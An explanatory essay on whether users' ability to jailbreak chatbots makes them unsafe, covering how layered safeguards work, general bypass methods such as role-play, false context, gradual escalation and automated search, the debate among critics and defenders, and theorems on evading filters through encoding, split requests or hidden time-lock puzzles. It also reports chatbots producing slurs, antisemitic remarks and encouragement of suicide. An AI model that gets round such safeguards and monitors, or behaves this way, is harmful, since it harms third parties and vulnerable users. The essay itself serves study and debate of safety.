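# Whether users' ability to manipulate chatbots is a safety problem, and how ease of bypass is measured

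## What chatbot restrictions are and how users get round them

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a product built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives. Without further training, such a program may continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a soup recipe. The companies that offer chatbots therefore set restrictions on what they will say or do, and enforce those restrictions with measures called safeguards. Users have been getting past safeguards for as long as these products have existed. A way of prompting that gets past them is called a jailbreak, and one successful use of it is a bypass.

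Some people think a chatbot is unsafe if its users can talk it out of its restrictions, while others think an occasional bypass is tolerable in a useful product. To follow this disagreement, readers need some idea of how the safeguards work, because "someone jailbroke the chatbot" can describe several quite different events.

### Where the word comes from

The term "jailbreak", as applied to chatbots, was borrowed from smartphones. After Apple released the iPhone in 2007, owners who wanted to install unapproved software found ways to remove the phone's built-in limits and called this jailbreaking. The name may go back further, to the "jails" that confine a program to one part of the file system on Unix systems.

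Chatbot users borrowed the word "jailbreaking" almost as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. OpenAI had acknowledged at the launch that the safety features would wrongly allow some requests and wrongly block others. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022), a blog post from ChatGPT's first week that the AI Incident Database keeps on file, reported that people bypassed those features in less than a day. Another post, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, collected the methods that users had found by that evening. The most famous early jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character that users asked ChatGPT to play. Newsio's *ChatGPT's jailbreak tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) dates the first version to December 2022. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* reported that users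 got DAN to produce output ranging from swearing to slurs and conspiracy theories.

The comparison with phones is loose. A phone's owner alters their own device, and the change lasts until an update undoes it. A chatbot runs on the company's computers, and its user gets round the restrictions without altering the model. The bypass usually lasts no longer than the conversation, and the company can watch it happen and respond.

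### The instructions and the model

Before a user's request, the model receives a system prompt, a block of instructions from the company that made it or from a developer who has built a product on it. These instructions might limit the assistant to discussing cooking, or have it refer people in distress to a helpline. Instructions from different sources can conflict, so OpenAI ranks its own above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company tells the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction in a conflict.

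This layer is weak because the maker's instructions and the user's message reach the model as one run of text. Markers show which part came from whom, but the model acts on them only because it was trained to. The maker also has to write the system prompt before the conversation starts, without knowing what the user will try.

The model then writes an answer, which refusal training should make a refusal. Unlike a simple keyword filter, the model can take account of the whole conversation so far. But it generally cannot check whether a user who claims to be a nurse is one, or know what the same person asked a rival's chatbot yesterday. OpenAI has partly filled this gap with "safety context", which brings together warning signs from a user's separate conversations, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026.

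Training a chatbot to refuse forbidden requests makes refusal more likely but does not guarantee it. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece based on all the text before it. Refusal training shows the model many forbidden requests and rewards it for declining, which raises the probability that it will refuse similar requests. This training does not reliably erase what the model has learned about subjects such as chemistry or hacking. A request that looks unlike the training examples may therefore be less likely to be refused. Most chatbots also choose among the likely continuations partly at random, so the same words can draw a refusal once and an answer the next time.

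GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, attributes misuse to the fact that generative AI cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones. No amount of training entirely removes this difficulty. The wording often doesn't show the difference, since a security engineer and a thief may ask about the same software flaw in identical terms.

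Companies therefore report refusals as rates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates the improvement because, according to the system card, OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so those models are bound to do badly on them. Even GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse roughly one hostile request in twelve.

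### Classifiers

Because models sometimes fail to refuse requests they should, companies add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that only detect and block forbidden material. A classifier that reads only the user's input has to judge a request before the model has answered it. One that reads only the output may miss a forbidden answer, because the answer can look innocent without the user's question.

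Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained its first "Constitutional Classifiers" on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. These classifiers judged inputs and outputs separately. They cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Further testing found attacks whose harm was apparent only when the question and answer were read together. Anthropic then replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. This more than halved the number of successful attempts by human testers but required 50% more computing.

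To reduce the compute needed, Anthropic added probes, very light classifiers that read the model's internal calculations instead of its words. Probes and text-reading classifiers each catch some things the other misses. In the finished system, a probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stage that uses more compute. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for Astra. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model determines whether to block the answer. In some higher-risk uses, a probe can also pause the text on the user's screen while a second check runs.

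These designs have predictable weaknesses. If the first stage, which uses less computing power, lets an exchange through, the better second stage never examines it. The strongest classifiers also cover only the few subjects that the company fears most, so a bypass on another subject may have fewer layers to get through. Every classifier also needs a threshold for blocking requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company set the threshold for Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in June 2026, so that the classifiers would block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" means that a jailbreak that gets past the classifier is more likely to reach only something harmless, but it also causes wrongful refusals.

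When a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malicious software, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation instead of blocking, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

### Monitoring and accounts

The last layer works on accounts instead of single messages. Anthropic summarises individual conversations and analyses the summaries together, which can expose activity that looks harmful only in bulk, such as an automated propaganda campaign. Its staff can then warn the user or close the account. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it rates as higher risk, and both companies allow some vetted organisations more than the general public.

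Monitoring of this kind can catch what the model and the classifiers miss, but often only after the user has the answer. It also depends on records. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company began keeping customers' data for 30 days with that model to find and shut down jailbreaks, a change that it says caused real difficulties with customers. A determined user can split a project across several accounts or companies' products so that each part looks permissible. OpenAI lists this among the threats it plans for, along with the theft of a trusted user's account.

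No layer is enough on its own, and companies do not claim that one is. They call the arrangement "defence in depth", meaning that the user has to get past every layer and each one misses different things. In covert tests reported in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026), investigators triggered denials, removals of information and account suspensions on live chatbots, and got round them.

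The layers also complicate any claim that a model "has fallen" to a jailbreak, because people can disagree about which layer counts as well as about what happened. OpenAI runs its published jailbreak tests on the bare model with the production classifiers switched off, so the results measure one layer and do not show how often a ChatGPT user would succeed. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker announced a prompt-based jailbreak of it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak and pointed to its classifiers and its testing before release.

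All of this applies to models that the company runs itself. Anyone who downloads a model with openly published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the maker's classifiers or monitoring, and can remove the trained refusals by editing the weights, so they don't need to manipulate it with prompts.

### The general kinds of manipulation

Most jailbreaks are written in ordinary language and need no special software. In role-play, the user asks the assistant to answer as a character who is free of the restriction. With false context, the user invents a reason or credential that would make the request legitimate. Gradual escalation starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps, so that no single message stands out. Rewording puts the same request in terms less likely to set off a refusal or a classifier. Repeated tries can work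 because the model's answers vary by chance. Automated search uses other AI models to rewrite a request and judge the results repeatedly until a version succeeds.

Users combine these methods freely. Makers have trained their systems to resist DAN, for instance, but GAO notes that role-play can still succeed, particularly in combination with other techniques. Some methods take much more effort than others. Making up a character requires no technical skill, whereas automated search usually requires some programming skill and money.

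Discussions of these attacks often include prompt injection, a different attack in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or document. The assistant reads the material while working for an innocent user and follows the planted instructions as though the user had given them. Both attacks exploit the model's difficulty in distinguishing whose instructions to follow, but in prompt injection the user is the victim, so it has little bearing on whether users can talk an assistant out of its restrictions. The terms overlap, since OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions and "indirect" for the outsider's attack. Figures for the two are also easy to mix up. The system card reports an attack success rate of 8.5% against Astra over 15 attempts per scenario, in tests with the security company Gray Swan, but that figure covers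 only planted instructions.

### Whom a bypass can harm

When a user gets a chatbot to help with a violent attack or a computer intrusion, the likely victim is a third party. When a user in despair gets instructions for self-harm, the victim is the user. When someone gets a chatbot to swear and posts the screenshot, this mostly damages the company's reputation.

OpenAI says it wants to prevent serious harm to "our users or others" and to maintain its "license to operate". In the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) treats instructions for self-harm and advice for a violent act as the same type of problem, because in both cases the model could do harm simply by doing as asked. It calls such cases particularly challenging because giving users control conflicts directly with preventing harm.

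The same technique can lead to any of these outcomes, so knowing that a jailbreak works is not enough to tell who is in danger, if anyone. Anthropic itself considers some manipulation harmless. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, it wrote that it does not intend to stop users from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, since it already publishes those prompts.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

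Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks little more than one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that unlocks most of the forbidden requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI defines it as one that works across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each, while Anthropic describes a prompt that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors". Neither definition specifies how many requests the jailbreak must unlock, and testers set different thresholds, so a report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak depends partly on the threshold used. Anthropic also recognises a minor jailbreak, which gets past the classifier but unlocks only the probably harmless requests that are blocked as a safety margin.

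A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI says it worries less about a single biology answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because it expects that someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated, tailored help to solve problems along the way. A narrow jailbreak would not provide that help. But the same document acknowledges that in cybersecurity, one narrow failure can still be serious if it supplies the step that the attacker could not manage alone.

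Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built with deep learning, the technique behind all current chatbots, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

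## The arguments over whether a bypass makes an assistant unsafe

People usually argue in a sentence or two that a manipulable chatbot isn't safe because users can talk it into anything. The argument is longer and easier to disagree with when its steps are written out.

1. The maker restricts certain behaviour because it could do serious harm.
2. Users can get the assistant to behave that way regardless, cheaply and with words alone.
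3. A product is unsafe if its users can cheaply get it to do something that could cause serious harm.
4. So the assistant is unsafe.

Premise 1 is true of only some restrictions, since others only protect the company's reputation or keep the assistant on topic. Premise 2 is a factual claim, and whether it is true depends on the product, the subject and the month. Most of the disagreement is over premise 3. Taken literally, it would make kitchen knives, cars and search engines unsafe too, so anyone who relies on it has to explain why a chatbot should meet a stricter standard. Critics have offered at least four explanations, and a rebuttal of one may not apply to the others.

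### Four versions of the argument

The simplest argument that a bypass makes an assistant unsafe is that it gives real help to someone who means harm. The most recent official statement of this view is GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). In covert tests, GAO's investigators got four widely used chatbots to produce information for attacks, and checked with experts and by other means that the information was feasible. GAO worries particularly about amateurs, because it thinks generative AI empowers "less-skilled individuals by filling knowledge gaps".

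The harm happens only if the answer is correct, the user lacks an equally good source, and the user acts on the answer. GAO's checks help show whether the answers are correct, but not whether the user needed the chatbot, because a patient person with a search engine might have been able to put together most of a workable plan.

Another argument, made in MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* (2026), is that bypasses show how little control developers have over their models. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Its memo treats jailbreaks as a symptom of this lack of control and gives little weight to what a jailbroken chatbot tells anyone. According to the memo, engineers do not write a language model's behaviour line by line. They "grow" it through automated training without fully understanding the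 result, and when it misbehaves they can only patch that case by trial and error. MIRI notes that users often find jailbreaks within hours of a model's release, and takes this as an early sign that the technology is very hard to control. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) offers a similar diagnosis without the warning about superintelligence. It compares refusal training to the cat-and-mouse game of computer security, in which developers block one specific attack while many similar ones stay open.

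MIRI overstates how easy jailbreaking is. Its memo claims that "just a few words" will jailbreak any AI to date, whereas GAO's testers ran into refusals and account suspensions, and reported only that each product took less than 12 hours to yield a plan. Twelve hours is not much of an obstacle to a determined attacker, though, so this weakens MIRI's claim but doesn't refute it. A bigger problem is that a failure someone worked hard to cause is weaker evidence about the maker's control than a failure nobody wanted. MIRI also gives examples of unwanted failures, and its Grok example is probably better evidence for the argument about control than any jailbreak. xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, complained that adjusting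 the instructions didn't help because the trouble lay deeper in the model.

Some critics are more interested in the model's values. A model can behave well on its training examples while learning a different rule from the intended one, and the difference appears only when circumstances change. AI safety researchers call this inner misalignment. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a forum essay from early 2026, treats jailbreaks as a test for it. The essay considers only requests that are clearly wrong, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. It argues that ignorance can't explain why a model answers them, since the model has read enough to classify the request as wrong and apparently still does so while answering. It also rules out bad instructions, because nobody rewarded such answers in training. Companies have strong commercial and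 legal reasons to fix the problem, it adds, yet superficial changes of wording or format keep working, and when a company patches one, users find another. The essay concludes that the model learned a set of narrow cues for refusing and never acquired the simple rule "don't help people cause obvious serious harm".

The essay argues against "alignment by default", the hopeful view that capable models will absorb human values from their training text without much difficulty. If that view were right, a rule this simple and this heavily reinforced should have been among the first that models learned to follow reliably.

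The last explanation concerns users who are themselves at risk, and MIRI's memo comes closest to making this argument. It cites an estimate by Sharma and colleagues (2026) of about 76,000 AI conversations a day with severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality, and it describes chatbots that fed delusions or encouraged suicide. But the chatbots in those cases went along with users in ordinary conversation, without being tricked, so a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not have helped.

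Any argument about bypasses has to account for users who invent a story or a false reason to get instructions for self-harm. These users deliberately trick the chatbot, but they are also the victims. The usual excuse, that whoever tricks a product is to blame for the result, seems much weaker in this case. It also matters less that the information is available elsewhere, because a refusal may still delay someone in a passing crisis or direct them to a helpline.

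### Accidents and adversaries

The fullest reply to the critics is *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (2023), in which Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue that people who panic about jailbreaks have misunderstood what refusal training is for. They use "model alignment" to mean methods that change the model itself, mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training.

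The three authors think the great success of training on human feedback was in preventing accidental harm. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would produce ugly stereotypes in response to innocent text. Meta withdrew its model Galactica within days, a couple of weeks before ChatGPT appeared, because it tended to produce biased nonsense. Training on human feedback largely solved this problem and made a consumer product possible. But a jailbreak is always deliberate, and they consider it silly to hold the developer responsible if a user tricks a chatbot into insulting them.

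They then sort the people who intend harm by their resources. A government looking for unknown flaws in software can train its own model. A scammer or a terrorist group with a small budget can pay someone to strip the refusals from a model with openly published weights. None of them needs to jailbreak ChatGPT. That leaves casual wrongdoers, such as a teenager who wants dozens of abusive messages that seem to come from different people. The teenager uses finished products and won't tinker with software, so refusals make this somewhat harder, and the company can also search its logs for known attacks and close the account. On this view, refusal training succeeds if it deters casual wrongdoers, and its failure against skilled ones is "irrelevant" because it was never a workable defence against them.

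In a comparison that people still use, Narayanan and colleagues liken a plain chatbot to a social media platform, whose moderators miss plenty of bad posts, most of which do little harm individually, and clean up afterwards. They say panic would be appropriate if chatbots were more like software security, where a single failure can be catastrophic and irreversible. Refusal training looks rather good compared with content moderation, since a trained model can sometimes recognise a kind of misuse that nobody listed in advance.

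In *Jailbreaking*, Tim Van hamme, a security researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what is convenient for attackers. He points out that a jailbreaker has to keep adapting to new defences, while someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model does the work once, so sensible attackers will prefer the downloaded model. He adds that a successful jailbreak gives the user little that search engines, textbooks and online communities don't already provide. But he expected this to change, and his article cites nothing later than 2024.

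The reply is convincing for insults and spam. For serious attacks, it depends on every adversary fitting one of the three groups, but someone who can't afford to train a model and needs the very best one fits none of them. In 2023 that may have described hardly anybody, since even the best chatbots were of limited use in a serious attack.

The reply is also narrower than people sometimes assume. Narayanan and colleagues explicitly exclude classifiers, so their essay is not evidence that safeguards as a whole are useless against skilled attackers.

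Narayanan and colleagues address MIRI's worry only in a footnote. They see no reason to expect a rogue AI to be more capable than people who use AI to do harm, and they argue that society will have to prepare for those people first. They conclude that whether alignment will protect us from rogue AI is "moot". That follows only if the same preparations would also work against rogue AI.

### Who controls a jailbroken model

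Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, arguing that jailbreaks are not evidence of poor control because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". This line confused at least one reader in the discussion of Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

Prompting is one way people steer a model. The maker steers it with training and a system prompt, the user steers it with a jailbreak, and the jailbroken model does what the user wants. The model doesn't pursue an aim of its own at any point in this process. As another commenter put it, the AI is not the jailbreaker. Even when an automated search uses one model to jailbreak another, a person started the search.

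Belrose and Pope's point that jailbreaks show humans controlling the AI is a good answer to anyone who sees a jailbreak as an AI escaping human control. It does not answer GAO's concern, because if anyone can steer the model with a well-chosen paragraph, so can a would-be bomber. It also doesn't show that the company controls its AI, since a user can undo a restriction the company meant to last.

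Their wider argument, which doesn't depend on jailbreaks, is that developers can observe and adjust everything inside a model, reset it, and rerun an experiment as often as they like, none of which anyone can do with a human. They therefore expect even superhuman AI to stay more controllable than people, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes objects that the evidence comes from today's language models and may be worthless for future systems that work differently, such as ones that permanently change as they think. Belrose replies in the comments that the argument holds for any system whose internals developers can adjust directly in training. Byrnes's objection also applies to pessimists such as MIRI, which reasons from present-day chatbots to much more powerful systems.

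Byrnes also argues that an easy technical solution would not be enough, because some people would still choose to build dangerous AI or fail to use the solution. One of his commenters adds that if many people have access to powerful AI, somebody will use it destructively. So if Belrose and Pope are right that AI obeys people, it matters more which people it obeys.

### Misuse or misalignment

A related reply is that a jailbreak is misuse, where a person uses the model for bad ends, and so provides no evidence about misalignment, where the model's own aims are wrong. The comments under *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* contain a long argument about this that makes more progress than most.

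One commenter argued that many jailbroken models have been tricked. The user tells a false story in which helping would be the right thing to do, and the model, which can't check the story, makes a reasonable moral decision based on it. The commenter saw the model's fault as gullibility, and even took such jailbreaks as a good sign, since a moral excuse could hardly work on a system that had absorbed no morality. Another reader mentioned *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys a planet because adults have told him it is a simulation.

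The opposing side answered that we would call a person unethical, not just gullible, if somebody talked them into a murder that they knew to be murder. Some jailbreaks contain no story, only an odd format or a string of apparent nonsense, which can't have persuaded the model of anything. The two sides disagreed about which kind of jailbreak is more common, though both admitted they weren't sure. One pointed out that researchers have collected jailbreaks from real use, so somebody could count each kind.

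There was a second objection, about what it means for a model to have values. A language model can produce many characters, and the helpful assistant is only the one that training has made most likely. A role-play jailbreak swaps in a different character. The assistant's values may be intact, on this account, but the assistant is no longer the one answering. The essay's author replied that users deal with the whole system, so a maker would have to train a good character and also make it hard to dislodge. Jailbreaks are strong evidence that the second task is not easy, and weaker evidence about the first. The commenter largely agreed about the second task. (The same commenter had cited a mathematical proof that jailbreaks are unavoidable, and withdrew part of the claim after rereading the paper.)

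Distinguishing misuse from misalignment helps people decide whom to blame and what to fix. It doesn't settle whether the product is safe, because the victim of an attack is no better off if the chatbot that helped had good values but was tricked. Jailbreaks do show that refusal training generalises worse than its makers hoped. Whether that means the chatbot has the wrong values depends on why the jailbreaks work, and there seem to be several reasons.

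### The price of a flexible product

Some defenders accept that users will always be able to misuse an assistant and regard this as a drawback of having a useful one. The best-developed version of this view is in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that refusal training will stay brittle because harm depends on context that the model often lacks.

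Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent email to steal someone's password. The criminal may have an AI model read public profiles, pick out suitable targets and write a personal message to each. Each task is ordinary on its own. The combination makes them criminal, and only the criminal knows about it. The model could judge better if it knew much more about the user, but it would then hold private information that someone else could steal. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Restrictions strict enough to stop the criminal would also stop a marketing department that wants a persuasive email. They would put the main defences "downstream" of the model, in email filters and browser warnings, and for biological weapons in checks on who buys the materials.

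This is hard to dispute for the persuasive email, but it works less well for the nerve agent recipe, which is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. There are also options between restrictions that are too strict and restrictions that don't work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that refusals create "friction" for casual wrongdoers, and a chatbot's maker can adjust how much.

Relying on downstream defences also poses a practical problem, because somebody has to build them. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that shares the essay's name, that schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended, and they described governments' efforts so far as underwhelming. They still think better defences are the right thing to spend money on, and they may well be right. Until those defences exist, though, more depends on the refusals than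 the argument implies.

### The 2023 case and the models of 2026

The case that Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar made in 2023 rested partly on the assumption that freely available models were good enough for most misuse. Stripping the refusals from such a model has become easier since then. The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes a method that takes very little effort, and quotes Noam Schwartz, head of the security company Alice, as saying "Now you can just do it from your phone". Freely available models have also improved. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that these models were only months behind the most capable closed ones. Both changes strengthen the assumption for scams and disinformation, which didn't need the best model even in 2023.

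The argument that an attacker could simply use a free model is weaker when the attack needs the best model. Each time a company releases a stronger closed model, a jailbreak may for some months give an attacker something that no free model can. Free models may also lag by more or less than the general few months on a particular task, such as finding flaws in software.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They say that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that AI could give attackers an advantage for a while. They are optimistic because something similar has happened before. For years, free programs have searched software for flaws faster than any human could, and defenders adopted them as standard tools. But attackers had the advantage for a time in the early internet, when a 15-year-old could knock major websites offline.

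Narayanan and colleagues conceded in 2023 that software security, rather than content moderation, was the right comparison for an assistant with access to private data. Google had connected its chatbot Bard to Gmail and Google Docs, so a prompt injection in an email could expose someone's data. They called it "extremely dubious" to make model alignment the main defence for such products.

The weakness behind that concession remains. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the programmer Simon Willison summarises research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models can't reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted text supplied by a user. What was an exception in 2023 has since become common. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues saw mounting evidence that AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions,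 can work for very long periods with little or no supervision.

The concession was about prompt injection, so it does not make every bypass by a user a security breach. But agents also make bypasses by users more dangerous, because a jailbroken agent may carry out an attack itself, while a jailbroken chatbot only produces text that somebody still has to act on. The comparison with content moderation assumed that individual failures were minor and that there was time to clean up after them. Neither is assured when an agent has access to payments or other people's computers. Narayanan and colleagues wrote that the comparison might stop being appropriate as AI systems gained autonomy.

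The comparison still fits a plain chatbot on everyday subjects but mostly doesn't fit agents. The US government seems to have treated one jailbreak as a security matter. In June 2026 it ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, apparently over a reported bypass, according to an Anthropic statement that Willison reproduced.

### Five questions of fact

Much of this dispute is about which comparison to use, but comparisons can't settle it. The argument about the model's values depends on why jailbreaks work. The rest of the disagreement reduces to five questions that evidence can answer.

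1. **How easy is a bypass?** MIRI's argument depends on this most directly. A restriction that anyone can remove in a few minutes says something different about the maker's control from one that a team of specialists needs weeks to defeat.

2. **Do the answers help?** A bypass counts as soon as the assistant stops refusing, but what it then produces may be vague, incomplete or wrong. For GAO's argument the answer has to take the user closer to causing harm.

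3. **Is the same help available elsewhere?** The fair comparison is with the best alternative that the same person could actually use at the time, whether a library book, a search engine or a free model without refusals. Van hamme's answer may have been right in 2024 and wrong for a model released last month.

4. **Does it happen in practice?** Attackers may prefer an easier route, as Van hamme expects, or may not use AI at all. In their 2025 essay Narayanan and Kapoor complained of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers really use it. They noted that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it contains whatever journalists found worth covering.

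5. **What does prevention cost?** Stricter restrictions also block nurses, novelists and security engineers. Some of that cost is itself a loss of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if makers train models to be useless at finding software flaws, defenders lose the tool, while a motivated attacker can train another.

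## Theoretical limits on robustness and the effect of repeated attempts

Several groups of researchers have tried to prove that any model can be jailbroken, as OpenAI and Anthropic already suspect. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the model, the filter or the user, so the theorems don't rule out every safeguard, though they can sound as if they do. None of them gives the probability that a real user will succeed, which depends on how often a single try works and how many tries the user gets.

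### Behaviour that training makes rare

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Refusal training reduces the bad source's weight, α, but they assume α stays above zero. The model continues a prompt in the manner of whichever source was more likely to have produced it.

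A user can therefore make the bad source dominate by writing sentences that it would be much more likely to produce than the other source. Each such sentence typically multiplies its odds by at least e^β, where β measures how easy it is to tell the two sources apart. Ignoring some smaller terms, the prompt needs about log(1/α)/β sentences, so its required length grows only slowly as α shrinks. With β at 5, the low end of the researchers' estimates for Meta's LLaMA models, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds fewer than 1.5 sentences to the prompt.

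A protective system prompt and the model's own refusals earlier in the conversation both count as evidence for the good source, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the proof shows that they only delay the user.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a 2023 chat model, Llama 2 13B, using two traits, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They couldn't extract a source of bad behaviour from the model, so they trained a second copy to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. The chat model adopted the unwanted behaviour after about three sentences, and a protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

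This is decent evidence that the mechanism applies to tone and opinions. It is weaker evidence about a nerve agent recipe, because text from a badly behaved source need not be accurate. The theorem also covers only the model itself, without added safeguards, and a classifier might well detect a prompt made up of several sentences of bad behaviour. The researchers see a "silver lining" in that a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt, so limiting prompt length could in theory protect it. However, they estimate that the limit would have to be about one to six sentences, and few people would want a chatbot that accepted only such short prompts.

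### Filters that cannot always be right

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably judge what a model's output means, so filtering may not catch every behaviour that training fails to remove. They start from Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort all possible code into malicious and harmless.

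They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length, so they add an argument that works for short outputs. Suppose the user asks the model to encode its answer, and the filter can't determine which codes the user can undo. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded forbidden text, because some reversible code turns one into the other, so a filter that must stop every encoded forbidden text has to block everything.

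This proof assumes a model that can apply any encoding without mistakes. Models in 2023 often made such mistakes, although Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model with a tool for running programs might not. The proof also holds the filter to an extreme standard. In practice, a filter can block text it can't interpret, and readable text rarely hides a coded message.

Their last argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that even a perfect filter would pass a harmful program if a user requested it as harmless parts in separate conversations. The user has to know how the parts fit together, which rules out many amateurs, though the model may be able to help with that too. The researchers conclude that companies should treat this as a computer security problem and rely on access controls and user monitoring, both of which the large companies now have.

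Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that could produce any text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases. No algorithm can decide whether code would do harm when run, so every filter for a ban on such code must make infinitely many mistakes.

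A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything harmless. It approves a long but finite list of common harmless outputs and blocks the rest. No single algorithm can produce such a list for every case, so the result does not show how to build a product, but it does mean that the theorem sets no minimum error rate. The theorem also does not rule out a perfect filter for a chatbot with a maximum output length. The expected damage from attackers depends on how many users are attackers, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does, none of which the theorem determines.

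According to the same work, a monitor can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions on an AI agent if it sees every action the running program takes and can stop each one. It can't prevent harm that lies in the contents of a file when writing the file is itself an ordinary action.

### Filters weaker than the model

Classifiers run on all traffic, so companies design them to use much less computation than the model itself. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can let harmful prompts through. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a time-lock puzzle, which its maker can set quickly but anyone else can solve only through a long calculation that extra machines don't shorten. The attacker then hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model computes for long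 enough to unlock the instruction and follows it, but a classifier that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which many cryptographers would accept. A bigger assumption is that the model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys whatever it finds in them, as the researchers designed it to do. They proved that some possible model defeats every prompt filter that uses little compute, but it doesn't follow that Claude or ChatGPT is such a model. The researchers admit that their design is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

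A companion theorem covers filters that read the model's output, including filters that use more computing power than the model. It applies only if the harm itself is hard to recognise. A business plan with a subtly discriminatory effect, which is close to the researchers' own example, might meet that condition, but bomb-making instructions usually don't, because an expert can recognise them.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. Their proof doesn't establish this for the models people actually use. It is still a reason to prefer safeguards that monitor the model's internals, such as Anthropic's probes, because the theorem doesn't cover them.

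More recent theorems have similar gaps. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider a program that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. They prove that if similar prompts get similar rewrites, and safe prompts pass unchanged, some prompts will not come out safe. If a safe prompt is gradually changed into a dangerous one, the program leaves every version alone up to the edge of the safe region. Because similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must leave the prompt at the edge alone too. That prompt is only borderline, so to prove that some prompts come out clearly unsafe, the researchers also have to assume that danger rises steeply beyond the edge. They list defenses the theorem doesn't cover, including refusal training, yes-or-no classifiers, output filters and human review, which make up most of what companies use.

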